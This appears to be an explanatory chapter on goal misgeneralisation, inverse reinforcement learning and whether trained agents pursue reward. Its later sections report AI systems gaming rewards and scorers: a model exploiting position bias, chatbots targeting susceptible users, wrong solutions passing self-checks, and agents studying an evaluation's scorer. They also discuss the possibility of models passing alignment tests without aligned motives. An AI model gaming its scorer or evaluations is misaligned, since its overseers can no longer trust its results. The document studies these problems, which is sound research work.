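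It is hard to predict which feature of a goal an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more. Both teams used agents that saw a maze as an image, so even fairly similar experiments can give opposite results.

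Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had the same goal throughout, while the other 96 trained on one goal and then on another. The researchers then tested every agent with all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that had never been part of a goal. Training had never rewarded a choice between two objects, yet the choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and predicted the agent's choices by

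$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

where σ is the function that turns a difference in reward into a preference in direct preference optimisation. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, this formula predicts that it will choose A over C about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest.

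Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second. Suppose an agent learns to reach a red cross and then a red diamond. Its preference for red grows stronger, but it values the diamond shape much less than it would if the first goal had been another colour. One likely reason is that an agent that already heads for red things will reach the red diamond anyway, so it learns little about shape. Two agents that finish training on the same reward can therefore pursue different things if their earlier training differed.

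### One policy, many rewards

An agent's behaviour might reveal its goal when the assigned reward doesn't. The CoinRun agent could have learned to move right or to find the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

The agent's value function gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. The policy and the value function had learned from the same rewards, but the policy fitted the goal of moving right, while the value function fitted the goal of touching the wall. There may therefore be no single answer to what the agent's goal is.

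Inverse reinforcement learning tries to answer this question systematically by inferring a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A room with two halves shows how large this set can be. At each step, an agent can stay where it is or cross to the other half. It receives r_L for each step in the left half and r_R for each in the right, with a discount factor of 0.9. An observer sees it always cross from left to right and then stay there.

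Under this policy, the right half has a value of V_R = r_R + 0.9V_R, and the left half has a value of V_L = r_L + 0.9V_R. The policy is best if being on the right is worth at least as much as being on the left:

$$V_R - V_L = r_R - r_L \ge 0$$

The observer learns only that r_R is at least as large as r_L. All of these rewards fit:

| Reward on the left | Reward on the right | If a door let the agent leave, for a reward of 0 from then on |
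|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | It would stay on the right, which is worth 10 |
| 0 | 1,000 | It would stay on the right, which is worth 10,000 |
| −10 | −9 | It would leave, because the right half is worth −90 |
| 0 | 0 | It would have no preference |

The zero reward in the last row fits any behaviour, so a method that looks only for a reward that fits may return nothing useful. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 doesn't change what the agent does. Subtracting 10 from both changes nothing inside the room, but it changes the agent's behaviour once the agent can leave. Like the moved coin, the door creates a situation in which explanations that used to predict the same behaviour predict different behaviour.

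An agent that sometimes makes the worse choice can reveal more. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents whose reward includes a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Such agents choose better actions more often, but not always. In the room, with a bonus of standard size, the odds of choosing the right half are

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})} = e^{\,0.9\,(r_R - r_L)}$$

If the agent chooses the right half 71% of the time, the odds are about 2.46 to 1, so r_R − r_L is about 1. The observer now knows the size of the difference as well as its sign. When rewards also depend on actions, one set of observations isn't enough, but Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

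### When the agent makes mistakes

These calculations assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. For people, nobody knows this exactly, and their mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word *planner* for whatever turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They show that any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is unknown. The agent that runs past the coin, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

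| What the agent values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Being far to the right | It chooses well |
| The coin | It wrongly expects the coin to be at the right-hand end |
| Being far to the left | It always chooses the worst action by its own standard |
| Nothing | It runs right whatever its reward is |

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because one can define each planner to predict the same actions everywhere. The proof is that for any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

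Scientists usually avoid such absurd explanations by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. In a sensible description of a person, running the planner on the reward gives the person's policy, and a few more lines turn this policy into a planner that ignores rewards. The absurd description is therefore never much longer than the sensible one. Another short addition to the sensible description reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner minimise it instead of maximising it. The behaviour stays the same, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

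They also argue that a sensible description is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. This is a conjecture, but the problem of reversed preferences doesn't depend on it.

The best reply starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's own conclusion. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope to find a small set that is sufficient. Their theorem shows that a machine needs such assumptions too, but not that they are hard to supply. One could assume, for example, that people usually choose fairly well, or study their mistakes when their goal is already known, such as when a chess player is trying to win.

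Another reply is that researchers can look inside an artificial agent as well as at its behaviour. They can change its estimate of how good an outcome is and see whether its choices change accordingly. That could rule out a planner that ignores every evaluation. Deciding which internal quantity counts as the agent's reward would still take some interpretation, and in the CoinRun agent the value function and the policy indicated different goals.

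The theorem matters little for predicting the CoinRun agent, because all four descriptions imply that it will run right. It matters more for an assistant that is supposed to give people what they want, because the assistant needs to know which description is true of those people.

### Turner's claim about reward

The same distinction applies to reward itself. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent during training but does not necessarily become what the agent pursues. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. If the task were to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would skip the pizza and take the reward.

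His argument rests on how a common family of methods changes the agent. In simplified form, a *policy-gradient* update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,A\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a|s)$$

Here w is the weights of the policy network and α is the size of the learning step. The last term is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely in state s. The reward enters only through A, which measures how much better things turned out than expected. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces an action, but the policy network doesn't receive it as an input.

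In CoinRun, the network's only input was the screen image. The 10 points for the coin made the preceding moves to the right more likely, whatever computation inside the network had produced them. The agent learned to run right without learning to seek the coin or the reward, as Turner's account allows. But this result is weak evidence about more capable systems, because the CoinRun agent probably could not represent its own training, while language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train and grade language models.

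Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay is about *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a model of the world. The method used for CoinRun is one of these. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Agents that plan are the clearest examples. The worm-eating foragers chose the plan with the highest predicted reward, so reward was what they maximised.

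This disagreement is partly about words, since a training algorithm can be designed to increase reward even if the policy it produces never considers reward. The more important objection is that Turner's argument shows only that reward-seeking isn't automatic. If a model sometimes gains extra reward by working out how its developers score it, a policy-gradient update will strengthen whatever led it to do so.

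### Which motivations training would select

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* to compare such possibilities. In their model, a motivation gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the motivation selected. Several different motivations could do well by this standard. An AI might care about its score, or it might have a long-term aim and behave well so that its developers deploy it. It might also have a mixture of habits, none of them about scores or deployment, that happens to produce highly rewarded behaviour.

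A small invented example shows what selection can and cannot decide. Suppose 99% of a model's behaviour comes from a motivation to solve the task and 1% from a motivation to score well. Solving the task earns an average reward of 0.90. Aiming for the score earns 0.92, because the scorer accepts a bad shortcut in a few cases. If each update multiplies the influence of a motivation by e^{r/0.1}, where r is its average reward, the odds in favour of scoring well grow by

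$$e^{(0.92-0.90)/0.1} \approx 1.22$$

The two motivations have about equal influence after 23 updates, and the motivation to score well accounts for 99% of behaviour after 46. If the developers repair the scorer so that both motivations earn 0.90, the odds stay at 1 to 99 however long training continues. When rewards are equal, as they were for the coin and the end of the level, the result depends on what the learner found easier or had already learned.

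In real training, a neural network's motivations may overlap, and an update may change several at once. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. It also acknowledges omitting an important possibility, that an AI might reflect on its motivations and change them. Selection during training would be a poor guide to the result.

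Selection continues after the last training update, as developers test their models and decide which to release, modify or discard. A motivation that produces good test results can therefore be selected for again. As with recommenders that change their audience, the whole process can reward behaviour that no single reward function specifies. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training might improve a model's results on alignment evaluations without changing its underlying motivations. If so, passing more tests of the same kind would reveal little about which motivation the model has.

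### Do trained models attend to how they are scored?

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a version of CoinRun for language models. The correct answer was always option A in a biased set of multiple-choice questions. The reward was right every time, but the model learned to choose answers by their position, and its behaviour also changed on data outside its training. This shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur in language models too. A model can exploit a weakness like this in its training without representing the scorer, because a preference for option A doesn't require it to.

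The chatbots that singled out susceptible users and the model whose wrong Countdown solutions passed its own checks come closer to attending to the scorer. In both cases, behaviour adapted to the scorer's weaknesses. Ordinary reinforcement could have produced this without any plan to deceive the scorer or any desire for reward.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in an incident that July seemed mainly interested in how an evaluation's scorer worked. This is more direct evidence of attention to scoring than a habit of choosing option A is. Still, an agent might study a scorer because it values a high score, because it wants to find out what the task requires, or because a good result would help it achieve something else.

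Researchers could use Turner's definition to separate some of these motives by giving a model a choice between completing a task that nobody will score and getting a high score without completing the task. A model that reliably chose the score would fit his description of a reward optimiser. If it chose the task, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have suspected a test and expected someone to score its choice.
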